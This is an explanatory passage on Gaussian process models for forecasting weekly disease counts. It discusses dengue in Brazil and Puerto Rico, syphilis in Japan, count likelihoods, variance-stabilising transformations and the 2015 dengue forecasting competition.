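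Before fitting any model, the team removed additive outliers (single weeks with values far from those of neighbouring weeks) as possible recording errors, though some may have been genuine peaks. The paper describes applying this step to each city's series and mentions no exception for the test years, so removing the outliers probably made the test easier for every model, especially one with a smooth kernel.

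The choice of correlation matters most for peaks. Albinati and colleagues preferred it to an error measure because it allows comparison between cities of different incidence. But correlation doesn't measure whether the forecasts are the right size. If 10, 20, 80 and 40 cases occur and the forecasts are 5, 10, 40 and 20, the correlation is 1, although the forecast peak is half the actual one. AUC has the same weakness, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. Neither measure tests the intervals, which the paper shows only in plots for six state capitals.

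### What the fitted hyperparameters show

Albinati and colleagues support their claim of interpretability with a table of the fitted hyperparameters. The table gives quartiles across cities for each hyperparameter separately, so the medians in different rows may come from different cities.

| Setting | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the recent-weeks part, *v*₁ | 0.039 | 0.101 | 0.186 |
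| Variance of the seasonal part, *v*₂ | 0.484 | 1.427 | 2.311 |
| Constant in the weather part, *v*₃ | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Length-scale of the recent-weeks part, ℓ₁ (weeks) | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Length-scale of the seasonal drift, ℓ₂ (weeks) | 41 | 58 | 99 |
| Length-scale within the season, ℓ₃ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Period, *p* (weeks) | 54 | 59 | 73 |
| λ² for temperature | 164 | 768 | 4,316 |
| λ² for humidity | 493 | 2,449 | 9,879 |
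| λ² for rainfall | 558 | 2,675 | 10,270 |

The seasonal part has by far the largest variance, about 14 times that of the recent-weeks part at the median. The team concluded that forecasts should draw on past years, but most of the model's information about the current outbreak also enters through the seasonal part. At the median settings, the seasonal part's correlation between a target week and the week four weeks earlier is 0.91, compared with 0.51 for the week one full period earlier. The recent-weeks part has a length-scale of 2 weeks, so its correlation at the four-week horizon is only 0.14.

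The seasonal part of the kernel also includes variation that isn't seasonal. Saad and Walker show that a periodic kernel contains a constant, equal to the variance of the curve's average over one full cycle. This constant is 47% of the kernel's variance for a length-scale of 1, and 79% for a length-scale of 2, the third quartile in the table. Multiplying the periodic kernel by a Matérn kernel turns the constant into a slow drift in the overall level of dengue, with no seasonal shape. A large *v*₂ can therefore mean strong seasons or that some years had more dengue than others.

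About three quarters of the cities had a fitted period of 54 weeks or more, and half had 59 or more. Yet Albinati and colleagues write that most cities had the expected yearly cycle, and that at least a quarter had a longer one because the dengue season shifted. A literal 59-week cycle would move the peak seven weeks later every year and put the dengue season in the opposite half of the calendar within four years, but the weather in these cities follows no such cycle.

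A more likely explanation is that the data contain too few seasons to determine the period. The first forecasts used two seasons, which give only one interval between peaks, and the last used four, which give three. If one year's outbreak peaked in mid-March and the next year's in early May, a period of about 59 weeks would fit them well. The kernel also penalises a wrong period only lightly. With a period of 59 weeks and a within-season length-scale of 1, points 52 weeks apart still have a periodic correlation of 0.77.

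An analyst who knows that a disease follows the calendar can fix the period at 52 weeks. Saad and Walker provide evidence for doing so from simulations that compared their GP, which discovers seasonality from the data, with the official US seasonal adjustment procedure, which imposes it. Imposing the season gave more accurate estimates of the seasonal component when the signal was moderately strong. The GP did better at ten of twelve horizons in the longest series, and neither method did better when the signal was weak. Four years of dengue data is a short series compared with those in the simulations.

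### Why different settings can fit equally well

The optimiser may add to the problem. Albinati and colleagues maximised the likelihood with a local search, which starts from one set of values and stops when no small change improves the fit. In his lecture slides *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, Williams warns that the marginal likelihood can have several such peaks, for instance one for a fast-moving curve with little noise and one for a slow curve with a lot. *Gaussian Processes*, in the manual for the software library scikit-learn, recommends repeating the fit from several starting values because the search can stop at the noisier explanation even when the other has a higher likelihood. The period is especially prone to this problem because, as Duvenaud and colleagues found, whole multiples of the true period often form their own peaks. A disease with a yearly cycle can therefore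 end up with a fitted cycle of two years.

Even a perfect optimiser cannot distinguish between settings that imply nearly the same data. For example, a Matérn 5/2 kernel with variance 1 and a length-scale of 10 weeks produces a typical week-to-week change of 0.13 on the log scale, as does one with variance 4 and a length-scale of 20 weeks. The two differ in how far the curve eventually wanders from its average, and estimating that requires a series many times longer than the length-scale. In the Brazilian cities, the median length-scale of the seasonal drift was 58 weeks, but the series was only 209 weeks long.

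The same difficulty affects the split between parts of a sum. Saad and Walker describe the seasonal and non-seasonal parts as competing to explain the variance. Suppose each part has a prior variance of 1, the noise variance is 0.1 and there is one observation. The observation reduces the standard deviation of the total to 0.31, but that of each part only to 0.72. The two estimates have a correlation of −0.91, so if the seasonal part is higher than the model estimates, the other part is almost certainly lower. More data help but can't remove all the ambiguity, because raising the seasonal part by a constant and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the fit unchanged. Analysts therefore need a convention, such as a seasonal part that averages zero.

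Seasonal estimates can take years to settle after an unusual event. Saad and Walker followed eight US economic series through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. For payroll employment and housing starts, the official procedure's largest revision to the seasonal estimate for the month of the shock came 37 months later. Their GP made most of its revisions within two to five months, and its measure of uncertainty rose well above normal in all eight series within three months. A dengue model fitted to a four-year series with one exceptional outbreak has far less data for separating that outbreak from the usual season.

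Weather and season are especially hard to tell apart. A linear kernel on weather is equivalent to a regression in which each coefficient has a normal prior with variance 1/λ². At the median, the temperature coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.036. If the logarithms are natural, a week one standard deviation warmer than average raises or lowers expected incidence by about 4%, compared with about 2% for rainfall and humidity. A one-standard-deviation change in the seasonal part multiplies incidence by 3.3.

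Weather may still matter a good deal for dengue. Albinati and colleagues suggest that the weather follows a yearly cycle in Brazil and that the seasonal part already captures it. Choosing lags by their correlation with dengue increases this overlap. When temperature and dengue both rise and fall once a year, the lag with the highest correlation is largely the one that lines up their cycles, so the shifted temperature closely resembles the seasonal curve. Only weeks that are unusually hot or wet for the time of year can separate the two effects, and a few years of data contain few such weeks. The table also does not show how much weather improves forecasts, which would require comparing forecasts made with and without it.

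### What a health official can learn from the model

A length-scale describes how long information stays useful. If a Matérn 5/2 kernel has a length-scale of 2 weeks, today's count is a poor guide to next month's, and a report delayed by four weeks arrives too late to help. Officials can use this to plan surveillance. But they cannot change the length-scale, and it does not show what would happen if the city sprayed for mosquitoes.

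Unlike a length-scale, a transmission rate in an SIR model measures how quickly infected people infect others, so an official can rerun the model to see what would happen if fewer contacts cut the rate by a third. A regression coefficient falls between the two. In a negative binomial model, a coefficient of 0.1 per degree means 10.5% more cases for each extra degree, other inputs being equal. An official can understand this immediately, but the coefficient may be no more causal than a length-scale. If temperature stands in for the season, the regression has the same problem as the GP, but the problem is harder to see.

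A GP's forecast mean is a weighted sum of past observations, as *Using the Equivalent Kernel to Understand Gaussian Process Regression* points out. A forecaster can therefore show the weights behind any prediction, and an official who distrusts the forecast can see which weeks raised it.

For example, suppose the quasi-periodic kernel from earlier has a 52-week period, a within-season length-scale of 1, a drift length-scale of 58 weeks and variance 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. The model forecasts four weeks ahead from only three observations. It gives a weight of 0.76 to the latest week, −0.23 to the same week last year and 0.33 to the target week's counterpart last year. The forecast is therefore about three quarters of the current level, plus roughly a quarter to a third of last year's rise over the same four weeks.

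Suppose the average is 20 cases, the latest count is 33, and last year the count rose from 24 to 54 over these four weeks. The forecast is 39 cases, but it would be 30 if last year's count had stayed at 24. An official can follow this reasoning and object, for instance, that last year's rise came from a virus type that is no longer circulating.

A badly determined hyperparameter can change these weights and therefore the forecast. If the period is set to 59 weeks, the Brazilian median, and everything else stays the same, the weights become 0.77, 0.13 and 0.05. Last year's rise then has almost no effect on the forecast, which drops from 39 to 34.

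Four years of weekly data give around 200 weights for each forecast, and neighbouring weeks often have weights of opposite sign that partly cancel, as weeks 1 and 2 did in the two-week example. A forecaster would have to group the weights before showing them to anyone, for example into the past two months and the same part of each earlier season.

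## Fitting a Gaussian model to counts

The forecast formulas for a GP assume that observations are normally distributed around the underlying curve, with the same variance every week. Case counts violate both assumptions. They are whole numbers that cannot fall below zero, and their distribution is skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones. Their variance is also larger when counts are high.

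Real case counts can be far from normally distributed. Huang (2026), in *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts*, studied weekly reports of four diseases from Japan's 47 prefectures. From 2012 to 2024, 45% of the weekly syphilis counts were zero, but the highest was 99. For amebiasis, a parasitic infection, 78% were zero. Normal noise makes little sense for counts this low, because a normal forecast of 2 cases with a standard deviation of 3 gives a 25% probability to a negative count.

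Analysts can transform the counts so that normal noise is a fair approximation, or keep the counts and replace the normal noise with a distribution for whole numbers.

### Logarithm or square root

A good transformation makes the noise roughly the same size every week. Near an expected count μ, a transformation multiplies small deviations by its slope, which is 1/(1 + μ) for log(1 + count) and 1/(2√μ) for the square root. The logarithm therefore suits noise whose standard deviation is proportional to the expected count, while the square root suits noise whose variance is proportional to the expected count. The table below gives the standard deviation after each transformation.

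| Noise in the counts | Scale | 25 cases expected | 100 cases | 400 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance equal to the expected count | log(1 + count) | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Variance equal to the expected count | Square root | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation 30% of the expected count | log(1 + count) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation 30% of the expected count | Square root | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

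Researchers disagree about the kind of noise in a given disease's counts. According to *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025), noise proportional to the count matches COVID-19 cases, while influenza fits a model whose variance equals its mean. But in *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026), daily influenza hospitalisations had a variance about 2.4 times the mean in 2022–23 and 2.7 times in 2023–24. If that ratio is the same in quiet and busy weeks, taking the square root of the counts still evens out the noise.

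For COVID-19, there is indirect evidence for the logarithm. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, estimated how forecast errors in Europe grew with the size of the forecast by modelling the weighted interval score (WIS) as proportional to a power of the forecast median. Their estimates of the power ran from 0.83 to 0.89, where 1 would favour the logarithm and 0.5 the square root. But forecast errors include mistakes about the trend as well as scatter in the reports, so they do not directly measure the noise to use in a GP.

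The two transformations also differ in their effect on weeks with few cases. A rise from 100 to 200 cases is about as large as a rise from 0 to 1 on the log(1 + count) scale, but about four times as large on the square root scale. A GP fitted to logarithms therefore has to account for large jumps caused by stray off-season cases. If it treats these jumps as noise, the estimated noise variance increases for the whole series, and forecasts follow a real surge less closely.

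The analyst adds 1 because zero has no logarithm, but the size of the constant is arbitrary. A single case after a week with none looks like a thousandfold increase if the analyst adds 0.001, and a 10% increase if the analyst adds 10. Bosse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the constant has little effect on counts more than 5 times its size and a negligible effect on counts more than 50 times larger.

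The marginal likelihood can help to choose a transformation, but only after a correction, because each transformation stretches the scale by a different amount and so changes the probability densities. The correction adds the logarithm of the transformation's slope at each observation to the log marginal likelihood. For a week with 100 cases, the added term is −4.6 for log(1 + count) and −3.0 for the square root.

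### Converting the forecast back to cases

A GP fitted to logarithms produces a normal forecast on the log scale, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. In cases, the forecast is skewed to the right. Ignoring the added 1, which hardly matters for large counts, its main summaries are

$$\text{median}=e^{m},\qquad \text{mean}=e^{m+s^2/2},\qquad \text{95\% interval}=e^{m-1.96s}\ \text{to}\ e^{m+1.96s}$$

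With a median of 100 cases and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, the mean is about 113 and the 95% interval runs from about 38 to 266, extending much further above the median than below it. The exponential of *m* is the median, so reporting it as the expected number of cases gives a figure that is 12% too low. Adding up such figures over a season underestimates the expected total.

The gap between mean and median widens with the horizon because growing uncertainty pushes up the mean. In the earlier two-week example, the median forecast halves from 48 cases in week 3 to 24 in week 6, but the mean of the underlying curve falls only from 55 to 39.

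For a square root forecast, the mean in cases is the median plus *s*². A median of 100 with a standard deviation of 2.5 on the square root scale, which is about as uncertain as the log example, gives a mean of 106 and a 95% interval from 26 to 222. A hospital that plans for the upper limit would prepare for 222 cases, compared with 266 under the log transformation. When counts are near zero, part of the normal forecast can lie below zero, and squaring it would turn negative values into positive counts, so the analyst has to cut the forecast off at zero first.

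### Why log-scale errors understate errors at the peak

An error on the log scale measures the ratio of forecast to actual cases. A forecast of 5 cases when 10 occur has a log error of 0.69, and so does a forecast of 500 when 1,000 occur, even though the second misses 500 patients instead of 5. A model can therefore look accurate in a study that reports only the RMSE of log counts, even if it badly underestimated the number of patients at the peak.

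Bosse and colleagues observed this effect in COVID-19 forecasts for Germany. Around the peak in May 2022, forecasts that kept rising after cases had begun to fall contributed heavily to the score in cases, but much less to the score on the log scale. Missing the start of an upswing affected the log-scale score more than the score in cases, because counts were still low.

The log scale also has advantages. Bosse and colleagues show that the log error equals the forecast horizon times the error in the average growth rate, so it measures how well a forecaster predicted the epidemic's speed. It also penalises overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally. If 200 cases occur, forecasts of 100 and 400 have the same log error, but the high forecast misses by twice as many cases. Scores in cases therefore favour forecasters who underestimate growth. Bosse and colleagues recommend using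 both scales, and a claim about peaks needs at least the case-scale score.

### A GP on the logarithm of the expected count

The other remedy leaves the data as they are. The GP describes the logarithm of the expected count, and a Poisson distribution describes how the reported count *y* scatters around it:

$$f\sim\mathcal{GP}(m,k),\qquad y_t\sim\text{Poisson}(\mu_t),\qquad \mu_t=e^{f_t}$$

The exponential keeps the expected count positive, and a week with no cases needs no added constant. *Bayesian Modeling with Gaussian Processes using the GPstuff Toolbox* (2012) also multiplies the exponential by an expected number of cases for each observation. An analyst can base that number on population, and the GP then describes how far the risk is above or below the expected level.

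A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean. If the mean is 100 cases, the standard deviation is 10 and about 95% of counts should fall between 80 and 120. Real counts usually vary more than this because infections come in clusters and offices may send reports in batches. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion. *Count data modeling and forecasting of malaria incidence* (2026) warns that a Poisson model can describe the mean well and still underestimate the variance.

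The negative binomial distribution has an extra parameter for this scatter, the size *r*, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_t)=\mu_t+\frac{\mu_t^2}{r}$$

With *r* = 10 and 100 expected cases, the standard deviation is 33, compared with 10 for the Poisson. As *r* grows, the distribution approaches the Poisson. Some software uses φ = 1/*r* instead, so the Poisson is the limit as φ approaches zero. *Gaussian process modelling of infectious diseases using the Greta software package* (2024) uses this definition but wrongly gives the limit as φ approaching infinity.

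Overdispersion also accounts for many zeros. Huang's syphilis counts have a mean of 2.75 and a variance 7.9 times as large. A Poisson distribution with that mean would produce 6% zeros, while a negative binomial with the same mean and variance as the data would produce 44%, close to the observed 45%. Part of this variance comes from differences between prefectures and years, which a changing mean can capture by itself.

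A GP can produce overdispersion without the negative binomial. If the analyst adds independent normal noise with a variance of 0.1 to *f* in each week of a Poisson model, the standard deviation for a mean of 100 cases rises to 34, nearly the same as for a negative binomial with *r* = 10. If a model includes both the noise and the negative binomial, their effects will be hard to estimate separately because either can account for the same scatter.

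*Shut and re-open* (2020), a study of schools and COVID-19 in Europe, used a mechanistic model's predictions as the mean function of a negative binomial GP. The GP modeled how actual cases differed from those predictions. Far from the data, the forecast therefore returned to the mechanistic curve.

### Approximations to the lost formula

With normal noise, the prior and the likelihood are both exponentials of quadratic expressions in *f*, and so is their product. This is why the forecast has an exact formula. A Poisson observation instead contributes

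$$p(y_t\mid f_t)\propto\exp\left(y_t f_t-e^{f_t}\right)$$

The term *e*<sup>*f*</sup> is not quadratic, so the posterior distribution, which describes the curve given the data, is no longer normal. Neither the forecast nor the marginal likelihood has a closed form, so analysts use one of three approximations.

The Laplace approximation finds the most probable curve and centers a normal distribution on it, with the same curvature there as the true posterior. For Poisson counts, this amounts to ordinary GP regression on the log scale with a noise variance of 1/μ for each week, where μ is the expected number of cases that week. The noise variance is 0.01 for a week with 100 expected cases and 1 for a week with 1 expected case. Weeks with many expected cases therefore constrain the curve far more than weeks with few.

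Variational inference also uses a normal distribution, but chooses its mean and covariance by maximising a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. The bound is the average log probability of the observed counts minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. Because the bound averages over all plausible curves, the method can handle a skewed posterior better than one based only on the peak.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws a long sequence of curves, each a random modification of the one before. The rules for accepting a change ensure that, in the long run, curves appear in proportion to their posterior probability. With enough draws, MCMC can approximate the exact posterior as closely as needed, but it may take a great many draws because successive curves resemble each other.

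The difference matters most for small counts. Suppose that before seeing the data the model expects a median of 2 cases in a week, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, and no cases occur. With a Poisson distribution, this single observation gives the following results:

| Calculation | Mean of *f* | Standard deviation of *f* | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the observation | 0.69 | 1.00 | 3.30 |
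| Exact, by numerical integration | −0.28 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Laplace | −0.16 | 0.73 | 1.12 |
| Variational | −0.28 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

The Laplace approximation overestimates the expected count by 15% because it is centred on the posterior's peak and misses the long tail towards low values. If the prior median is 20 and 33 cases occur, the overestimate is less than 2%. The variational approximation is nearly exact here, though slightly too narrow.

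To forecast reported cases, the computer then draws a curve from the posterior and draws a whole number from the Poisson or negative binomial distribution around it. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* used this procedure with a different smooth model. All three approximations repeat the GP's matrix calculations many times, so long series often need sparse approximations as well.

### Syphilis in Japan

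Huang tested a GP count model on weekly syphilis notifications, which rose from 875 in 2012 to 14,829 in 2024. The model was a zero-inflated negative binomial regression, which gives zero more probability than the negative binomial alone does. GPs described the remaining effects of place and time. Huang fitted the model by MCMC, adding auxiliary random variables to make each step of the calculation Gaussian again.

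The main competitor was Huang's own neural network, which also produced negative binomial forecasts. Its inputs were the time of year and recent counts in the prefecture, its neighbours and the whole country. Every method forecast one to four weeks ahead and was refitted once a year. Huang scored the forecasts by WIS over 677 weeks. The neural network averaged 0.503 and did at least as well as the GP.

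This is weak evidence against GPs, because Huang had developed the network on the syphilis data. The GP also took so much computation that Huang ran it only on syphilis, and some of its parameters converged slowly, which added an unmeasured random error to its score. The test used final counts, so it did not show how either method handles reporting delays. Still, the extra computation did not appear to improve the forecasts.

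Even with a count distribution, Huang's network produced 95% intervals for national totals that contained only 81% to 92% of outcomes across the four diseases. The network treated the scatter in different prefectures as independent given past counts, so high and low counts cancelled too much in the total, making the intervals too narrow. A GP with independent negative binomial noise in each place has the same weakness if a reporting backlog or other shock affects many places at once.

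### Noise that changes from week to week

Heteroskedastic noise has a variance that differs between observations, so the GP formulas need a separate variance for each week instead of a single σ². With a negative binomial, the variance changes automatically with the expected count. An analyst can also set the noise levels directly, as Johnson and colleagues did with three levels in their dengue competition model.

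A model without heteroskedastic noise can have acceptable average coverage but poor coverage at the peak. Infections with enterohemorrhagic *E. coli*, another disease in Huang's study, average 203 a week nationally at the seasonal peak and 10 at the low point. Even with Poisson scatter alone, the standard deviations would be about 14 and 3. Suppose a model predicts both averages exactly but uses one standard deviation of 10.3, which matches the average variance of the two weeks. Its 95% intervals would cover about 84% of counts at the peak and almost all counts at the low point, for an average of 92%. The interval at the low point would run from −10 to 30.

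Prediction intervals also cover too few observations when a count model allows too little scatter. In the influenza data of *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters*, 15–20% of days fell outside the 95% band of a Poisson model, compared with about 5% for a model with a variance of 2.5 times the mean. *Prediction Regions for Poisson and Over-Dispersed Poisson Regression Models* (2020) reports a similar improvement for daily COVID-19 deaths in the United States, though it was measured on the same days used to fit the model.

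A Cedar News item, *Accounting for Overdispersion Improves Prediction Interval Coverage in Early Outbreak Models* (November 2026), describes a comparison of normal, Poisson and negative binomial noise on new outbreaks. The researchers combined each type of noise with an exponential curve for early growth and with a Gompertz curve, which flattens as cumulative infections level off. Both curves have a fixed form, so none of these models is a GP. The headline result therefore supports modelling overdispersion, but the comparison did not test whether a flexible curve helps.

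Estimates of the reproduction number, the average number of people infected by one case, have the same problem. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* shows this in simulated epidemics, where the true value is known. In German COVID-19 data, *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?* found that Poisson intervals were so narrow that they were hard to tell apart from the estimate on a plot. Switching to a negative binomial made the intervals considerably wider.

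A better noise model cannot correct a forecast that gets the trend wrong. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Johansson, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% in the growth phases of three waves. Coverage that low probably reflects unforeseen changes in transmission as well as noise.

Very wide intervals do not solve the problem either. In *Probabilistic forecasting of monthly dengue cases using epidemiological and climate signals*, a negative binomial regression with climate inputs produced one-month-ahead 90% intervals that were 23 cases wide in outbreak months and covered 83.3% of outcomes. A negative binomial autoregression avoided more extreme misses, but largely because its intervals were 126.5 cases wide.

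### Which remedy suits which series

On the log scale, the noise variance of a negative binomial count is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\mu}+\frac{1}{r}$$

A GP fitted to log counts with a single noise variance can represent 1/*r* but not 1/μ. If *r* is 10, the noise variance is 0.101 for 1,000 expected cases and 0.11 for 100, so a constant works well. The variance rises to 0.2 for 10 expected cases and 1.1 for one expected case, although the approximation is rough when the expected count is that low.

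For a large city or a whole country with hundreds of cases every week, a log transformation is usually better than a negative binomial GP, because it keeps the exact formulas and gives nearly the same answer. If the variance is proportional to the mean, a square root transformation is better than the log. For small districts and rare diseases with many zeros, the negative binomial GP is worth its extra computation.

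Many series fall into both groups within a single year. More than half of the weekly *E. coli* counts in Japan's prefectures were zero, yet one reached 216. A log transformation with constant noise would suit the outbreak but not the quiet months, whereas a negative binomial GP can handle both.

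## Matching the current season to past ones: the 2015 dengue forecasting competition

A kernel based only on time gives little weight to seasons from long ago, however much they resemble the current one. In the quasi-periodic example above, the correlation between the same week in two seasons fell to 0.05 when the seasons were three years apart. Johnson and colleagues developed a different method for a dengue forecasting competition that the US government held in 2015. They replaced elapsed time in the inputs with a description of the kind of season each week belonged to, so a severe season from ten years ago can influence the forecast for a severe season today.

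### The competition

The organisers describe the rules and results in *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics* (Johansson, Apfeldorf and colleagues, 2019). Sixteen teams received weekly counts of laboratory-confirmed dengue, starting in 1990 for San Juan and in 2000 for Iquitos. Each city's season began just after the week with the lowest average incidence, so it started at the end of April in San Juan and the beginning of July in Iquitos. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, also published population figures, weather station records, satellite rainfall and a satellite measure of vegetation for both cities. Teams could use other data only if the organisers approved it and every competitor could get it, according to a rival team's paper, *Ensemble method for dengue prediction* (Buczak and colleagues, 2018).

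Each team forecast the peak week, the peak size and the season total every four weeks from week 0 to week 48, making 13 forecast dates per season. The teams first submitted forecasts for four training seasons, 2005/2006 to 2008/2009. They then had to finalise their models before receiving the data for four test seasons, 2009/2010 to 2012/2013, and had two weeks to submit those forecasts. For practical reasons, the organisers released the test data all at once, so they had to trust the teams to ignore data from after each forecast date.

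Each forecast assigned a probability to every bin in the table below. The last column gives the log score of a null forecast, which assigns the same probability to every bin.

| Target | Bins in San Juan | Bins in Iquitos | Null log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak week | 52 single weeks | 52 single weeks | −3.95 |
| Peak size | 50 cases wide, then 500 or more | 15 cases wide, then 150 or more | −2.40 |
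| Season total | 1,000 cases wide, then over 10,000 | 100 cases wide, then over 1,000 | −2.40 |

A team that gave a 30% probability to the correct bin for the peak size scored −1.20. Several teams gave the actual outcome zero probability, which scores minus infinity. For one of their comparisons, the organisers replaced these zeros with 0.001, which scores −6.9.

### Four inputs instead of a date

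Johnson and colleagues described each week with four numbers.

| Input | Meaning | When the forecaster has it |
|---|---|---|
| Week of season | 1 to 52 | Always |
| Sine wave | A smooth wave that repeats every year | Always |
| Starting level | Incidence as the season begins | At week 0 |
| Severity | −1 for a mild season, 0 for a moderate one, 1 for a severe one | Only after the season |

The kernel is a squared exponential with a separate length-scale for each input:

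$$k(x,x')=v\,\exp\!\left(-\sum_{j=1}^{4}\frac{(x_j-x'_j)^2}{2\ell_j^2}\right)$$

Here *x* and *x′* are the lists of inputs for two weeks, which do not include the year. The GP models transformed counts, and the examples below use the square root.

To see what the kernel does, suppose the length-scales are 4 for the week, 1 for the sine wave, 2 for the starting level on the square root scale and 1 for severity. The forecaster wants to predict week 20 of a severe season. The correlations with other weeks are then:

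| Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Week 20 of a severe season ten years ago, same starting level | 1.00 |
| Week 20 of a severe season whose starting level differs by 2 | 0.61 |
| Week 16 of the current season | 0.58 |
| Week 20 of a mild season, same starting level | 0.14 |

The model gives more weight to the severe season from ten years ago than to the current season's count from four weeks earlier. It can forecast months ahead without an equation for transmission because it has past counts for every week of the season, and the kernel gives more weight to those from similar seasons.

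The starting level gives some information about the coming season, since an epidemic already under way in April has a head start. It also distinguishes past seasons of the same severity, because few of them began at exactly the same level. Without it, the model would have only three distinct curves.

The sine wave lets the curve change faster at the times of year when the wave is steep. It does not make the first and last weeks of the season more correlated, even though its value is nearly the same in both, because this kernel multiplies the similarities for the four inputs. An extra input can therefore only lower the correlation between two weeks.

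On the day of the forecast, all the inputs except severity are already known for every remaining week. A model that uses rainfall needs either a rainfall forecast or a long enough lag between rain and cases.

### Estimating the severity of an unfinished season

Severity is a latent variable for the current season, meaning that nobody can observe it directly and the model has to infer it. Johnson and colleagues choose the value that makes the weeks observed so far most probable, given the past seasons:

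$$\hat{s}=\arg\max_{s}\;p(y_1,\dots,y_j\mid s,\ \text{past seasons})$$

The team chooses the severity *s* that maximises the predictive likelihood, which is the probability the model's forecast gives to the actual counts. For each candidate *s*, the model uses the ordinary GP formulas to forecast weeks 1 to *j* of the current season from past seasons. The team repeats the search at each forecast date. Severity enters the kernel as a number, so the estimate can fall between the three severity codes.

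The table gives a made-up example of how the estimate changes. It lists typical counts in past seasons of each type and the counts for a new season.

| Week | Mild | Moderate | Severe | New season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 16 |
| 12 | 9 | 36 | 81 | 64 |
| Peak | 16 | 81 | 196 | ? |

For simplicity, assume that the square root of the expected count changes linearly with severity, and that errors in different weeks are independent and have the same variance. The best estimate of severity is then the one with the smallest sum of squared errors on the square root scale. After week 4 the estimate is 1, because 16 cases is what a severe season would have. The count has not risen by week 8, so the estimate drops to 0.2. After week 12 it rises to 0.5. The forecast for the peak goes from 196 cases to 100 and then to 132.

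These swings come from the small number of weeks, and they are large because seasons differ little early on. A moderate and a severe season differ by 7 cases in week 4 but by 115 at the peak, so an error of a few cases in an early count can change the forecast peak by dozens. Reporting delays would make such errors common, but the competition used final counts and so did not test their effect.

Choosing a single best value for severity also ignores how uncertain that value is. In the example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7 on the square root scale, the severity estimate after week 12 has a standard error of 0.19. The 95% range for severity is then 0.13 to 0.87, which corresponds to a peak of 93 to 178 cases. A forecast that treats 0.5 as the true severity leaves out this uncertainty, so its intervals tend to be too narrow early in the season. Averaging over all plausible severities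 would correct this but take more computation.

### Noise that depends on severity

Weekly counts scatter more in severe seasons than in mild ones, even after a square root transformation. Johnson and colleagues therefore gave each severity class its own noise variance, which applies to every week of the past seasons in that class.

Part of this noise is real variation between seasons rather than reporting error, because the kernel treats two past weeks with the same inputs as measurements of the same underlying value. If one severe season peaked in September and another in November, their counts for October could differ by hundreds of cases. The starting level can separate the two seasons to some extent, and the rest of the difference goes into the noise variance for severe seasons. This may improve the intervals for single weeks by making them wide enough to cover seasons of different shapes.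 But the formulas treat noise as independent from week to week, while a late season runs below the usual curve for many weeks and then above it for many more. Independent errors tend to cancel in a season total, so the interval for the total can still be too narrow.

Forecasting the current season requires a noise variance as well as a severity. Each severity class has its own noise variance, but an estimated severity of 0.5 lies between two classes and so has none. Johnson and colleagues therefore make three forecasts, assuming in turn that the season has the noise of a mild, a moderate or a severe one. They then combine the forecasts, weighting each by how well its assumption accounts for the weeks observed so far.

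Suppose the three noise standard deviations in the example are 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. At the best severity, the squared errors for the three observed weeks add up to 1.5, so the likelihood of a standard deviation σ is proportional to

$$\sigma^{-3}\exp\!\left(-\frac{1.5}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This gives 0.40, 0.63 and 0.47. Dividing by their total gives weights of 27% for mild noise, 42% for moderate noise and 31% for severe noise. Three weeks are not enough to determine the noise level, but it greatly affects the width of the forecast interval. With a forecast peak of 132 cases, noise alone gives a 95% interval from 111 to 156 if it is mild and from 91 to 181 if it is severe.

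The mixture partly fixes the weakness of ordinary GPs described earlier, that a surge in cases cannot widen the forecast intervals. If counts vary more than expected from a mild season's noise, weight moves to the severe hypothesis and the intervals for all remaining weeks widen.

### San Juan in 2005/2006

The 2005/2006 season was the first that teams had to forecast in San Juan. At week 0, in late April 2005, the GP had data from 15 complete seasons and a starting level for the new one, but no new counts from which to estimate its severity. The forecast therefore had to allow for either a mild or a severe season, and the range of possible peaks was wide.

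Week 16 ended in mid-August. San Juan's median peak week is 22.5, so in a typical year this is the last stage at which a forecast could give a hospital more than a month's notice of the peak. By then the model had 16 weeks of counts for estimating the season's severity, and that estimate largely determined which past seasons would guide the forecast of the peak.

By week 24, in mid-October, the usual time of the peak had passed. The peak forecast at this stage depends mainly on whether any later week will exceed the highest count so far. This is still hard to predict, because weekly counts are noisy and can dip for two or three weeks before rising further. The simulated trajectories include the observed counts for past weeks, so all those in which cases keep falling have the same peak week and peak size. The forecast probability then concentrates in a single bin for each target.

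At week 32, in early December, 20 weeks remained, most of them in the quiet part of the year. Most of a typical season's cases have occurred by then, so the forecast of the season total can't change much. Johansson and colleagues found that most models improved as the season went on, though the skill of some levelled off or fell late in the season. Across all teams and targets, the log score improved by 0.043 per week. Over 24 weeks, that is equivalent to assigning almost three times as much probability to the outcome that occurred.

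### What the team entered, and how it ranked

Johnson and colleagues entered the competition with a hybrid that combined a GP with a negative binomial regression, not the pure GP described so far. They revised the pure GP after the contest, and its error figures come from an analysis they did when they had already seen the test seasons. The competition results therefore apply only to the hybrid.

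The difference matters because contest teams had to choose their models before they received the test data, a strict rule to guard against tuning. The revised GP still forecast each season from earlier weeks only, but its designers could see which choices had worked, which makes even a sensible change, such as a different noise model, easier to find.

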